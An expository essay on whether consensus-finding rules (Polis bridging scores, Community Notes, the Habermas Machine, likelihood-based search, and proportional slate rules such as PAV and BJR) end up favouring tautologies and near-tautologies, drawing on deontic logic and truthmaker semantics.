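Some voters use a statement mainly to rule out cases they fear. Suppose Gwen endorses a statement exactly when it allows none of the cases she fears. If she fears $30 but not $15, she endorses "$15" and rejects the weaker statement "$15 or $30", so the weakening premise fails.

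This reading reverses the premise. If voters endorse a statement when it rules out every case they fear, strengthening the statement never loses an endorsement, because it only removes cases. A contradiction rules out every case, so everyone endorses it. Among consistent statements, if there is a case that nobody fears, the statement that allows only that case has full support. Only people who fear none of the possible cases endorse the tautology.

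Philosophers have studied a similar notion called strong permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, an entry on the logic of obligation and permission, describes a formal version in which an action is strongly permissible if carrying it out guarantees an acceptable result. A voter who treats an endorsed statement as a permission to the legislature would want the same guarantee, that every way of acting on the statement is acceptable.

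Everyday permissions with "or" seem to work like this. In slides on permission, Starr quotes the logician Georg Henrik von Wright, who observed in 1968 that when someone tells us we may do this or that, we normally understand that we may do either. In symbols, P(p or q) holds exactly when both P(p) and P(q) do, where P means "it is permitted that". Philosophers call this free-choice permission. So a host who would let a guest have tea but not whisky would not say "you may have tea or whisky".

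Free choice and weakening can't both be valid for permission. If they were, permission to post a letter would entail permission to post it or burn it, which would entail permission to burn it. Many accounts treat weakening as valid and free choice as something a speaker suggests without strictly saying it. Their defenders can point out that the suggestion is easy to cancel, as in "you may have tea or coffee, but I forget which". *Free Choice Permission is Strong Permission* accepts that free-choice inferences can be defeated, but argues that they come from the meaning of the permission itself. If so, someone can grant a permission and refuse its weakening without inconsistency.

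### Ross's letter and Professor Procrastinate

The letter example comes from the philosopher Alf Ross, who described the corresponding puzzle for obligations in 1941. In standard deontic logic, "it is obligatory that the letter is mailed" implies "it is obligatory that the letter is mailed or burned". This follows from the principle of Inheritance, that if something is obligatory, so is everything it entails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone who burns the letter then has the excuse that they met at least one obligation.

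Inheritance is the weakening premise with "I endorse" replaced by "it is obligatory that". A participant who endorses "the city should mail every household a ballot" may well reject "the city should mail every household a ballot or burn the ballots".

Standard deontic logic also makes every tautology obligatory. The encyclopedia raises the objection that nothing seems to have been obligatory when the universe contained no rational agents. One reply is to read "it ought to be that p or not p" as the harmless claim that contradictions ought to be false, but this reading has little to do with what anybody should do. Some participants who read "the city should raise the wage or not raise it" might agree because they see nothing to object to, while others might disagree because it isn't a demand.

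Ross's example adds an alternative, whereas the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986, removes a clause. In the version that Blumberg and Hawthorne discuss, an editor invites Procrastinate to review a book on which he is the only fully qualified specialist. The best outcome is for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, a less qualified but more reliable reviewer will write it.

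Many people judge that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but deny that he ought to accept. Jeffrey's averaging reproduces this pattern. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, accepting and not writing is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. If he has a 10% chance of writing once he accepts, the desirability of accepting is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, which is worse than declining.

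A drafter who shortens a proposal may lose support in the same way. Some residents of a mining town might support "close the mine and retrain the miners" but oppose "close the mine", because they expect the retraining won't happen if it isn't in the text. In the earlier clause model, deleting a clause never lost a vote, because people endorsed a proposal whenever they accepted all its clauses. These residents instead judge a proposal by what they think it would lead to.

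The chance that Procrastinate won't write the review need not be high. Blumberg and Hawthorne vary the story so that he will quite probably write it, but if he accepts and doesn't, several universities close and thousands of academics lose their livelihoods. They still hear "he ought to accept" as false and "he ought to accept and write" as true. So it isn't enough to reply that people ignore the outcome in which he writes because it is unlikely.

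Jackson and Pargetter thought that both judgments were correct. Their view, actualism, holds that what someone ought to do depends on what would actually follow. In a passage in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they concede that Procrastinate then ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and write, although he can't do both. They answer that he can still do everything he ought. The reason he ought to say no is that he wouldn't write after saying yes, and that would no longer be true if he did say yes and write.

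Other philosophers keep Inheritance. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attribute Ross's paradox to an elementary confusion. Hector-Neri Castañeda says nobody who knew that John ought to mail the letter would merely say he ought to mail it or burn it. On this account, the weaker sentence is true but odd to assert, because it suggests that burning the letter would be all right.

Blumberg and Hawthorne offer evidence for Inheritance from another sentence, "Procrastinate has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept". It sounds contradictory, and just as bad with its halves reversed. If both halves were true, as Inheritance's opponents believe, it is hard to see why people couldn't say so. By contrast, "he ought to accept and write, so he ought to accept" sounds fine.

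To explain both sets of judgments, they propose that people evaluate "ought" against a list of alternatives, ranked by something like expected value. When someone considers only whether Procrastinate ought to accept, the alternatives are his immediate options, accepting and declining, and declining ranks higher. "He ought to accept and write" makes no sense against that list, because the list doesn't distinguish accepting and writing from accepting and not writing. Listeners therefore switch to a list that does, on which accepting and writing ranks highest. Inheritance holds as long as the list stays the same.

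The weakening premise can fail despite this defence of Inheritance. A ballot may present "close the mine" on one screen and "close the mine and retrain the miners" on another. Someone who answers each with a different list of alternatives in mind can reject the first and endorse the second, and the organiser will record the pattern that the premise rules out. If both statements are on the same screen, the same person may notice the tension and change one answer.

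A weaker statement's oddness could also affect votes, even if the inference is valid. A participant may reject "mail the letter or burn it" because of what it suggests. That matters because the premise is about the endorsements people record, not what they are logically committed to. But voters are judging somebody else's sentence rather than asserting it themselves, so they may overlook the oddness and ask only whether the sentence is true. How often they do this is an empirical question, so experiments on how people judge weaker sentences matter here.

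### Common ground as a shared part

Suppose Mia thinks the minimum wage should be linked to inflation (C) and set at $15 (A), while Noor thinks it should be linked to inflation (C) and set at $20 (B). The strongest statement that follows from both views is "(A and C) or (B and C)", which is equivalent to "C and (A or B)", meaning that the wage should be linked to inflation and set at $15 or $20. But if someone asked what the two women agree on, the natural answer would be C alone.

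The philosophers Stephen Yablo and Kit Fine have developed accounts of meaning that support this answer. Both consider not only the set of cases a statement allows but also the particular ways it can be true, called its truthmakers. Rothschild (2016) explains in *Yablo's semantic machinery* that "A or B" can be true because A is true or because B is true, but can be false in only one way, when both are false. "A and B" has one way of being true and two ways of being false.

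Yablo uses the ways a statement can be true or false to distinguish its parts from its other consequences. A consequence is a part if each way for it to be true is implied by a way for the original to be true, and each way for it to be false is implied by a way for the original to be false. C is a part of "A and C" by this test. If "A and C" is true, so is C, and one way for "A and C" to be false is for C to be false. "A or B" is not a part of A, because one way for it to be true is for B to be true, and nothing that makes A true implies B. So the common part of "A and C" and "B and C" is C.

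Rothschild illustrates the difference with the weather. If Mary thinks it is raining and cold, and Lisa thinks it is raining but warm, they agree that it is raining. But if Mary thinks it is snowing and Lisa thinks it is raining, it seems wrong to say they agree that it is raining or snowing, even though this follows from what each of them thinks. The usual explanation of why a disjunction sounds odd is that it suggests the speaker doesn't know which option is true, as in "Mary likes ice cream or peanuts". Rothschild argues that this doesn't explain the weather case, because a speaker can say that two people agree on a disjunction while knowing exactly what each of them believes.

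If people endorse a statement exactly when it is part of their view, they would also endorse any part of that statement, because a part of a part is itself a part. Dropping a clause would therefore never lose a vote. Mia, who accepts "link the wage to inflation and set it at $15", would also accept "link the wage to inflation". But adding an alternative with "or" could lose votes, because "$15 or $20" isn't part of her view. Even the tautology "the wage should be $15 or some other amount" isn't part of it. The weakening premise would thus hold for dropping clauses but not for adding alternatives.

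But Rothschild's example of stolen cookies raises a difficulty. If Mary thinks Bill stole them and Lisa thinks Ted did, it sounds right to say they agree that someone stole the cookies, but wrong to say they agree that Bill or Ted did. Yet if Bill and Ted are the only possible thieves, the two statements are true in exactly the same cases. Rothschild suggests that "Bill stole the cookies" may have two parts, that there was a theft and that Bill was the thief, and that "someone stole the cookies" expresses the first. He leaves open whether Yablo's account of parts is what we ultimately need.

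The same difficulty arises with wages. People who want $12, $15 and $20 may all consider "there should be some minimum wage" part of their view, but not "the wage should be $12, $15 or $20". If so, counting only shared parts would discard the list, which rules out 27 of the 30 wages, and keep a near-tautology that contains no "or". In the inflation example, it would discard the fact that neither Mia nor Noor wants a figure other than $15 or $20. A mediator might find that fact more useful than the part they share.

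## Rules that pick a single statement

Whether the weakening premise holds depends on what participants mean by their answers. The organiser determines whether the other two premises hold by choosing the rule that turns answers into a winner and deciding which candidates to admit.

### Bridging scores

A statement gets a high bridging score only when opposed groups each support it. *Bridging Systems* (2023) uses the term "diverse approval" for support from people who would normally disagree. Such a score makes it harder for one side's demands to win, but it does not necessarily make it harder for empty statements to win.

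The simplest version is max-min agreement. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, the score of s is the lowest a(s, G) among the groups. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used it in a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025).

Polis instead multiplies the groups' estimated agreement rates to get a statement's group-informed consensus score. Small and colleagues estimate each group's rate as (1 + A)/(2 + N), where A is the number of people in the group who agree with the statement and N is the number who vote on it. The added 1 and 2 make the rate one half if nobody has voted. If we ignore these added numbers, a statement with 75% agreement in each of three groups scores 0.42, while one with 100% agreement in two groups and 10% in the third scores 0.10.

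If the groups stay fixed, neither score can fall when someone switches from "disagree" to "agree", so both satisfy the scoring premise. If the weakening premise also holds and the same people vote on every statement, no statement has a higher agreement rate than the tautology in any group, so the tautology wins under both formulas.

But Polis has no fixed groups. It maps participants by their votes and clusters those who are close together, so a changed vote can also change the groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval but came 11th out of 12 candidates because of where the group boundaries fell. This couldn't happen to a tautology that everybody accepts, since it would have 100% agreement in any group.

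Blair and colleagues propose using many splits of the participants instead of one. Each statement y splits participants into those who approve it and those who don't, and a statement x scores well if it has support on both sides of many splits. In one version, the score of x on a split is 4w(1 − w)a₁a₂, where w and 1 − w are the shares of participants on the two sides and a₁ and a₂ are the approval rates of x there. The overall score of x is the average over every y. A statement that everybody approves has a₁ = a₂ = 1 on every split, so no statement can score higher.

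They treat the scoring premise as part of what bridging means. If everyone who approves one statement also approves another, they count the more widely approved statement as more bridging. They suggest rating comments for substance and giving platitudes less weight, but the weights would apply to the splits, so a platitude would count for less as y and could still win as x.

A designer could break the scoring premise by subtracting the gap between two groups from their average agreement. A statement with 60% agreement in both groups would then score 0.60. If agreement in one group rose to 90%, the score would fall to 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. But breaking the premise doesn't help if the score is still highest when everybody agrees, and under this rule a tautology that everybody accepts would score 1, the maximum.

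### What Polis does with a pass

Polis participants can also decline to take a side, using a button labelled "Pass/Unsure" in the interface shown in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, defines the agreement rate as agreements divided by all votes. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the rate as much as a disagreement does.

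Suppose a group has 20 members.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 15 | 5 | 0 | 16/22 = 0.73 |
| Raise the minimum wage or don't raise it | 12 | 0 | 8 | 13/22 = 0.59 |
| The same tautology, if the eight who passed had not voted | 12 | 0 | 0 | 13/14 = 0.93 |

The tautology loses although nobody disagrees with it. The scoring premise still holds, but the weakening premise fails because at least three people agree with the stronger statement and pass on the weaker one. If Polis left passes out of the total, the tautology would win easily.

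Someone who finds a tautology pointless may still press "agree" rather than pass, since they are not unsure about it.

Passes also affect how many people see a statement. Polis chooses what to show next using the priority formula of Small and colleagues, which includes the factor 1 − P(pass), so a statement that most people pass on soon reaches few new voters. Another factor favours statements that help to place people on the map, which a statement cannot do if everybody votes the same way on it. But agreement raises the priority too, so a tautology that people agree with would keep being shown.

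### Statements that set a group apart

Polis also scores statements by representativeness to find those that best describe one group. For agreement, the score is the group's agreement rate divided by everyone else's. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments*, the software combines this ratio with a measure of statistical confidence before selecting statements.

Suppose a conversation has 100 people, 20 of them in one group. If all 100 agree with a tautology, its representativeness for the group is (21/22)/(81/82), or about 0.97. If 18 people in the group and 24 of the other 80 agree with a demand for a $20 wage, its representativeness is (19/22)/(25/82), or about 2.8. This measure violates the scoring premise because every agreement from outside the group lowers it, so a statement everyone accepts gains nothing.

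Weaker statements still keep some of their advantage. Suppose everyone in the group wants at least $15 and everyone else wants at most $12. "At least $13" is weaker than "at least $15", but both have full support inside the group and none outside, so they tie. Weakening a statement doesn't lower its score until outsiders begin to agree with it. Because the score penalises agreement from outsiders, an organiser can't use it to find what everybody has in common.

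### Community Notes

Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach explanations to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original model, which predicts the rating that rater u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

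predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's score, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain.

The software chooses these numbers to minimise

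Σ(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²).

The first sum runs over all ratings, and the other two terms penalise large values. The penalty on the i terms is five times the penalty on the f terms, so the fitted model attributes support to viewpoint where possible. In the 2022 version, notes scoring at least 0.40 were labelled "helpful", those scoring −0.08 or less were labelled "not helpful", and those in between needed more ratings.

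Suppose, for one note, that the other numbers are fixed at μ = 0.3 and iᵤ = 0 and that every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1.

| Raters at +1 and −1 | Who rates the note as helpful | Share of helpful ratings | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | everybody | 100% | 0.69 |
| 10 and 10 | only those at +1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 18 and 2 | only those at +1 | 90% | 0.20 |
| 10 and 10 | nobody | 0% | −0.30 |

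The note in the third line has 90% support but scores no higher than the note with 50%, because the viewpoint term explains who supports it.

If the organiser asked twenty balanced contributors whether they agreed with the note "this post is either accurate or inaccurate", all of them could say yes, and it would score 0.69. If the organiser asked whether the note was helpful, they would presumably all say no, and it would score −0.30. The formula is the same, so the protection against tautologies comes from asking about helpfulness instead of agreement. In terms of the three premises, a helpfulness rating is an endorsement that can fall when a statement is weakened.

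The model can also break the scoring premise, because losing a "helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose ten raters with a viewpoint of 0.5 and one with a viewpoint of 2 all rate a note as helpful. With the other numbers as before, its score is 0.67. If the rater at 2 switches to "not helpful", the score rises to 0.98. The score estimates support at viewpoint zero, and the fitted line now slopes downward as viewpoint rises, so it is higher at zero than at 0.5. This can happen only with a lopsided panel. When the viewpoints balance, every extra "helpful" rating raises the score, so a unanimous note scores highest.

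Konya and colleagues ran the same model on "agree" votes, without the protection of the helpfulness question. They kept statements with a slant close to 0 and a score close to 2, and added those that passed a threshold for max-min agreement. A tautology that everyone accepted would do well on both tests. However, participants wrote the candidate statements in answer to specific prompts, so few of them may have been tautologies.

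Asking about helpfulness isn't a complete safeguard either. Wojcik and colleagues warn that people may rate an uninformative note as helpful because it fits what they already believe, so they also measured whether notes changed readers' minds. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by an 84% majority of helpful ratings, the reduction was 22%. So informative notes could win without the model's viewpoint term, though notes chosen with it had a larger effect. Both rules used helpfulness ratings, so the survey can't show what a vote on agreement would have chosen.

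Notes that opposed groups agree on can still make strong claims. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X published 27% of the notes about scams and fraud but only 13% of those about Ukraine and Russia, and raters on both sides readily recognise fraud. A note such as "This shop takes your money and sends nothing" tells a customer a great deal, even though it is uncontroversial among people who have checked.

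### Rankings and vetoes

Some rules use rankings instead of ratings. The Habermas Machine selects drafts by Schulze's rule, which first counts how many voters prefer each statement to the other in every pair. It then links majority victories into paths. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a path from A to C, which is as strong as its narrowest victory. A statement wins if no other statement has a stronger path to it than it has to that statement.

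If every voter likes a weaker statement at least as much as a stronger one, nobody strictly prefers any statement to the tautology. No path therefore leads to the tautology, so it is unbeaten, though other statements may tie with it.

The result can change if people rank statements by viewpoint rating. For example, the three people who want exactly $12, $15 and $20 might rate a statement by the overlap between the wages it allows and the wages they want.

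| Comparison | Prefer the left | Prefer the right |
|---|---|---|
| "$12, $15 or $20" against the tautology | 3 | 0 |
| "$12, $15 or $20" against "$15" | 2 | 1 |
| The tautology against "$15" | 2 | 1 |

The comparisons with "$12" and "$20" come out like those with "$15", so Schulze's rule picks the list. But if no one has drafted the list, the tautology wins. The people who want $12 and $20 rate "$15" at zero and the tautology at one thirtieth, and a ranking records which is rated higher but not by how much. The tautology therefore beats each exact figure by two votes to one, even though its ratings total 0.1 and those of each figure total 1. Viewpoint ratings can protect against tautologies when the organiser adds them up, but that protection can be lost if they are turned into rankings.

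The designers of the Habermas Machine chose Schulze's rule because exact duplicates of a draft don't affect the result. If a model writes 99 interchangeable empty drafts and one informative draft, an empty draft is no more likely to win than if the model had written only one of them. Chooi and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only drafts that every voter treats alike, and few differently worded drafts will meet that condition.

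Their main objection is that Schulze's rule lets a slight majority override everybody else. They propose the proportional veto core, which gives every coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with a share c of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer a set of alternatives that makes up more than 1 − c + ε of the language model's output, where ε is a small tolerance. With ε at zero, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the model's output to it. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. In simulations with model-written preferences, Schulze's rule sometimes chose statements that remained blocked even at a large ε.

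If nobody strictly prefers anything to the tautology, no coalition can block it. If people rank statements by viewpoint rating, a coalition sometimes can. In the wage example, all three people prefer "$12, $15 or $20" to the tautology. They are the whole electorate, so c is 1, and they can block the tautology if that statement makes up more than ε of the output. But suppose the model writes only the three exact figures and the tautology, each a quarter of the time. To block the tautology alone, a person would need to prefer more than two thirds of the output to it, and each person prefers only a quarter. Larger coalitions can't block it either, because no two people prefer the same figure to the tautology.

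The core may contain many statements, so a statement in it doesn't necessarily win. If Dana, Elif and Finn from the bridge example are indifferent between all the statements they endorse, "the bridge will reopen in spring or summer" is in the core alongside the tautology. An organiser could choose the core statement with the most content without overriding anyone's veto.

### The likelihood of a text

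Blair and Larson measure a participant's utility by how likely that participant's language model is to write a text, instead of using votes on finished drafts. Their search builds a statement token by token to make the lowest utility in the group as high as possible. One version, beam search, keeps several promising beginnings at each step. Another looks a few tokens ahead before choosing each one.

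Suppose the text so far is "The minimum wage should be". Gwen's model continues with "$15" with probability 0.8, and Omar's with probability 0.1 because he wants $18. After "$15", both models stop with probability 0.9 and write "or" with probability 0.05. After "or", Gwen's model writes "$18" with probability 0.4 and Omar's with probability 0.8. After "$18", both stop with probability 0.9.

| Continuation | Gwen's model | Omar's model |
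|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| $15 or $18 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

The disjunction allows the wage Omar wants, but it is less likely than "$15" under both models, including his own. The minimum of the utilities satisfies the scoring premise, so the weakening premise must be the one that fails. It fails because the utility depends on a statement's exact words rather than their meaning, so even "pay should rise" and "wages should go up" would get different utilities.

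The method therefore does not generally favour logically weaker statements, but it may favour stock phrases. For example, both models might assign a higher probability to "We must balance the needs of workers and employers" than to any particular figure. In Blair and Larson's experiments, the search's statements suited the least satisfied participant better than those of the Habermas Machine and other methods did. This result concerns fairness, and an uninformative sentence could also score well on such a test.

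### Surprising support and separate verdicts

The rules so far mostly give their highest score to unanimous agreement. The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, does not. People answer a factual question and predict how others will answer it, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly answer "yes". Those who know the answer is "no" also know that many others get this wrong, so they predict little support for "no", and "no" turns out to be more popular than the group predicted.

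An organiser could score statements in a similar way, by subtracting average predicted support from actual support. If everyone accepts a tautology and expects everyone else to, it scores zero. A proposal with 60% support scores 20 points if people expected 40%. This breaks the scoring premise, because the score also depends on predictions. But those predictions may have little to do with a statement's content. A statement with 5% support beats the tautology if people expected none, and a near-tautology can win if people underestimate how many others accept it. The method's original justification is that better-informed people know what others get wrong, which doesn't easily carry over to questions about what people want.

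Another option is to decide each item on a fixed agenda separately. If Ana, Ben and Chloe vote this way on the higher minimum wage and the tax break, each item has two supporters out of three, so the group adopts both. Only Ana endorses the whole package, while all three endorse the tautology. The package still wins because the rule doesn't compare support for whole statements. The rule also can't return an empty statement, because it must decide every item.

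Such a package may have no supporters. If three voters each reject a different one of three items, every item passes by two votes to one, but nobody accepts the whole package. If the items are logically connected, the verdicts can contradict each other, as in the court case Gärdenfors describes. The package's content also depends on who writes the agenda, and an agenda of trivial questions will produce a trivial package.

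### Paying for content

The most direct remedy is to reward content in the score. The clause model assumes that each person accepts each clause with probability 0.8 and endorses a proposal only if they accept every clause. In this model, an organiser could multiply a proposal's support by its number of clauses, m.

| Clauses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 100% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% | 26% |
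| Support × clauses | 0 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.57 |

The tautology now scores zero, but the winning proposals have four or five clauses and only 41% or 33% support. Support is similarly low at acceptance rates other than 0.8. If each clause has acceptance rate p, a proposal with m clauses scores m·pᵐ, which peaks where its support, pᵐ, is about 1/e, or 37%. Raising p therefore makes the winner longer but does little to raise its support. When 95% of people accept each clause, for example, the best proposals have 19 or 20 clauses and 38% or 36% support.

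An organiser who cares more about support can multiply the square of support by the number of clauses. The winner then has two clauses and 64% support. Adding a fixed bonus for each clause works much less well. If a proposal's score is its support plus 0.05 per clause, and proposals can have up to ten clauses, the tautology wins with a score of 1, compared with 0.61 for ten clauses. If proposals can have up to twenty, the twenty-clause proposal wins with 1.01, although only about 1% of people support it. Each further clause reduces support by less than the one before, so the best score is always at one end of the range.

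If the organiser measures support by mean credence and content by Popper's measure, the two always add up to 1, so their sum can't distinguish between statements. Their product is highest when the mean credence is one half, which would be a strange aim for a statement of common ground.

It may be simpler to set a minimum level of support and choose the statement with the most content among those that reach it. In the clause model, a threshold of 50% gives three clauses with 51% support, a threshold of 75% gives one clause, and a threshold of 90% gives none. The organiser decides openly how much support to give up. This rule breaks the scoring premise because support above the threshold no longer counts.

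All these rules need a measure of content, and participants who know the measure can exploit it. If the organiser counts clauses, a drafter can split one demand into three sentences or add clauses that nobody disputes.

### Filters on the candidates

An organiser can change the list of candidates instead of the score. On Polis, moderators can remove off-topic statements, and participants must keep each statement under 140 characters, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Participants*. Neither rule would exclude "The minimum wage should be more than $1", which is on topic and has 39 characters.

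Filters like these don't affect the scoring premise or the weakening premise. So, as with a ban on tautologies, at least one best-scoring statement in a finite pool is one the organiser can't weaken further without breaking the filter's rules. A limit on length may even remove more strong statements than weak ones, since it excludes a proposal with ten detailed clauses and some long lists of alternatives but allows short platitudes.

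*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) measures what share of the factions among simulated lawmakers consider a statement representative of them. A longer statement could raise this share by addressing more factions, so the study limits statements to 200 tokens. Near-tautologies easily fit within this limit, but the rating would count against them because it measures how well a statement represents a faction.

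A filter can also test content directly. In the clause model, requiring at least three clauses gives a statement with three clauses and 51% support, the same result as requiring majority support and maximising the number of clauses. But a near-tautology can pass a content test that ignores what the participants want. Suppose a statement about the minimum wage must rule out at least 15 of the 30 possible wages, and everyone in the group wants something between $10 and $20. "Between $6 and $20" rules out exactly 15 wages, none of which anyone wants, so it passes the test despite being a near-tautology for this group. To exclude it, the organiser would have to require that a statement rule out something some participants want, which would usually lose some of their votes.

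## Rules that pick a proportional slate of statements

A single winning statement has to suit the whole group, and weak wording helps it do so. A slate can instead include one statement for people who want a minimum wage of $12, another for those who want $15 and a third for those who want $20, so no statement has to please everybody. But a rule may still fill the slate with near-tautologies, depending on how it counts support.

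### Slates chosen by approval votes

Most of the theory comes from committee elections, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and a rule uses the approvals to fill k seats. In 2023, Daniel Halpern and colleagues applied this theory to statements, treating each statement as a candidate and each "agree" as an approval.

Suppose nine voters have three seats to fill with statements about a wage. Three voters want exactly $12, three want $15 and three want $20, and each voter approves every statement that allows the wage they want. Statement a is "the wage should be $12", b is "$15" and c is "$20", so each has three approvals. The other candidates are three near-tautologies that all nine voters approve: t1 is "more than $1", t2 is "less than $30" and t3 is "between $5 and $25".

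Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives a slate one point for the first statement on it that a voter approves, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. It adds up the points from all the voters and picks the slate with the highest total. The points shrink so that a large group gains less from each extra statement, which makes it easier for smaller groups to be represented. In the example, {a, b, c} scores 9, because each voter approves one statement on it. The slate {t1, t2, t3} scores 9 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 16.5.

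Theorists also judge slates by conditions instead of scores. With n voters and k seats, a group of n/k voters (here three) is large enough to deserve a seat. Justified representation (JR) requires that if at least n/k voters all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve a statement on the slate. Extended justified representation (EJR) applies the same idea to larger groups. If at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one of them must approve ℓ or more statements on the slate.

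Six candidates make twenty possible slates of three.

| Slate | Number of slates | PAV score | JR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three near-tautologies | 1 | 16.5 | yes | yes |
| Two near-tautologies, one exact figure | 9 | 14.5 | yes | yes |
| One near-tautology, two exact figures | 9 | 12 | yes | no |
| Three exact figures | 1 | 9 | yes | no |

All twenty slates satisfy JR. Any slate with a near-tautology does so whatever the other two statements are, because every voter approves the near-tautology. The slate {a, b, c} is the most informative about what these voters want, but it fails EJR. Because all nine voters approve t1, t2 and t3, EJR requires at least one of them to approve three statements on the slate, and each voter approves only one of a, b and c.

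JR can even require a weaker statement than voters would choose. Suppose three voters still want $12 but the other six each want a different wage. Three exact figures can then satisfy at most five voters. That leaves at least four who all approve t1, so every slate of exact figures violates JR.

If the weakening premise holds, the earlier argument about single statements also applies to all three rules. Replacing a statement on the slate with a weaker one that isn't already there never reduces the number of statements any voter approves. The PAV score therefore never falls, and a slate that satisfied JR or EJR still does. Banning the near-tautologies would only move the problem to the next-weakest statements. If the candidates were the three exact figures and the three pairs "$12 or $15", "$12 or $20" and "$15 or $20", each voter would approve two of the pairs, and a slate of the pairs would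 have a PAV score of 13.5, compared with 9 for the exact figures.

PAV and EJR both assume that voters are better off when more of the candidates they approve are selected. This makes sense if the candidates are politicians or parks. But three near-tautologies represent someone who wants $12 hardly any better than one does, and worse than the statement "$12" does.

### One statement for each person

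In generative social choice, Fish and colleagues treat each statement as expressing a whole viewpoint, and they want each participant to have one statement that represents them well. They considered letting each statement cover only part of a viewpoint, with a participant's claim to representation spread over several statements. They rejected this because it would lead to slates of "vague, inoffensive statements", which would be of little use for learning what people think.

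They illustrate the choice with two people and two seats. The names and descriptions are added here.

| Statement | Pia's rating | Raj's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pia's specific position | 3 | 0 |
| Raj's specific position | 0 | 3 |
| A general statement | 2 | 2 |
| Another general statement | 2 | 2 |

The version of EJR for ratings adds up each person's ratings of everything on the slate. The two general statements give Pia and Raj a total of 4 each, while the two specific ones give them 3 each, so this version rules out the specific slate. If each person counts only the statement that represents them, the specific slate gives them 3 each and the general slate gives them 2.

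Fish and colleagues' condition, balanced justified representation (BJR), follows the second way of counting. The organiser assigns each participant to one statement on the slate, with n/k participants per statement (rounded up or down). A group of at least n/k participants has a complaint if, for some level θ, they all rate some statement at θ or higher and all rate their assigned statements below θ. The slate satisfies BJR if some assignment leaves no group with a complaint. With two people and two seats, one person is a large enough group. Pia and Raj can each complain if they rate their assigned statement below 3, so only the slate with the two specific statements satisfies BJR.

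The equal-sized assignment deals with a separate weakness of JR. Suppose two of three people approve statements x and x′, while the third approves y and y′. The slate {x, y, y′} satisfies JR, although it gives two of the three seats to statements that only the third person approves. Under BJR, one of the first two people would have to be assigned to y or y′ and would have a complaint. "Balanced" therefore refers to the size of the groups, not to how informative the statements are.

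The table of Pia and Raj's ratings doesn't settle whether specific statements are better, because it leaves out a statement that joins the two general ones. In a 2025 follow-up, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia point out that two statements can be written one after the other. If a person's rating of the joint text is the sum of their ratings of its two parts, Pia and Raj would each give it a 4, and BJR would then reject the specific slate too. They prove that under this assumption their version of BJR implies EJR. The assumption is reasonable for two substantial points that a person cares about separately, but much less so for near-tautologies. Under the earlier overlap formula for viewpoint ratings, someone who wants exactly $12 rates "more than $1" and "less than $30" at 0.034 each. The two together allow 28 wages, so that person rates the joint statement at 0.036, barely more than either one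 alone.

### The greedy process

To find a slate that satisfies BJR among all possible statements, Fish and colleagues assume that they can query a language model in two ways. In a discriminative query, they ask how a given participant would rate a given statement. In a generative query, described earlier, they ask for the statement that maximises the r-th highest rating in a group. With nine participants and three seats, the process works as follows.

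1. Ask for the statement whose third-highest rating among the remaining participants is as high as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Predict how each remaining participant would rate it, assign it to the three who would rate it highest, and remove them.
3. Repeat until the slate has three statements.

If the model answers both queries perfectly, the slate always satisfies BJR. Suppose a group of at least three people all rate some statement s at θ or higher. The whole group was still present at the start of the first round in which the process removed one of them, so the third-highest rating of s was at least θ. The process therefore chose a statement whose third-highest rating was also at least θ. The removed member is among the three people who rate that statement highest, and so rates it at θ or higher, which means BJR holds for this group.

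The proof holds for any ratings, including those that satisfy the weakening premise, under which every participant rates a tautology at least as highly as any other statement. A slate that repeats one tautology three times then satisfies BJR, because anyone who rates some statement at θ or higher also rates the tautology at θ or higher. Fish and colleagues allow repeats, and an organiser who didn't could use three differently worded tautologies. The greedy process could also return such a slate, since a tautology would be a correct answer to every generative query.

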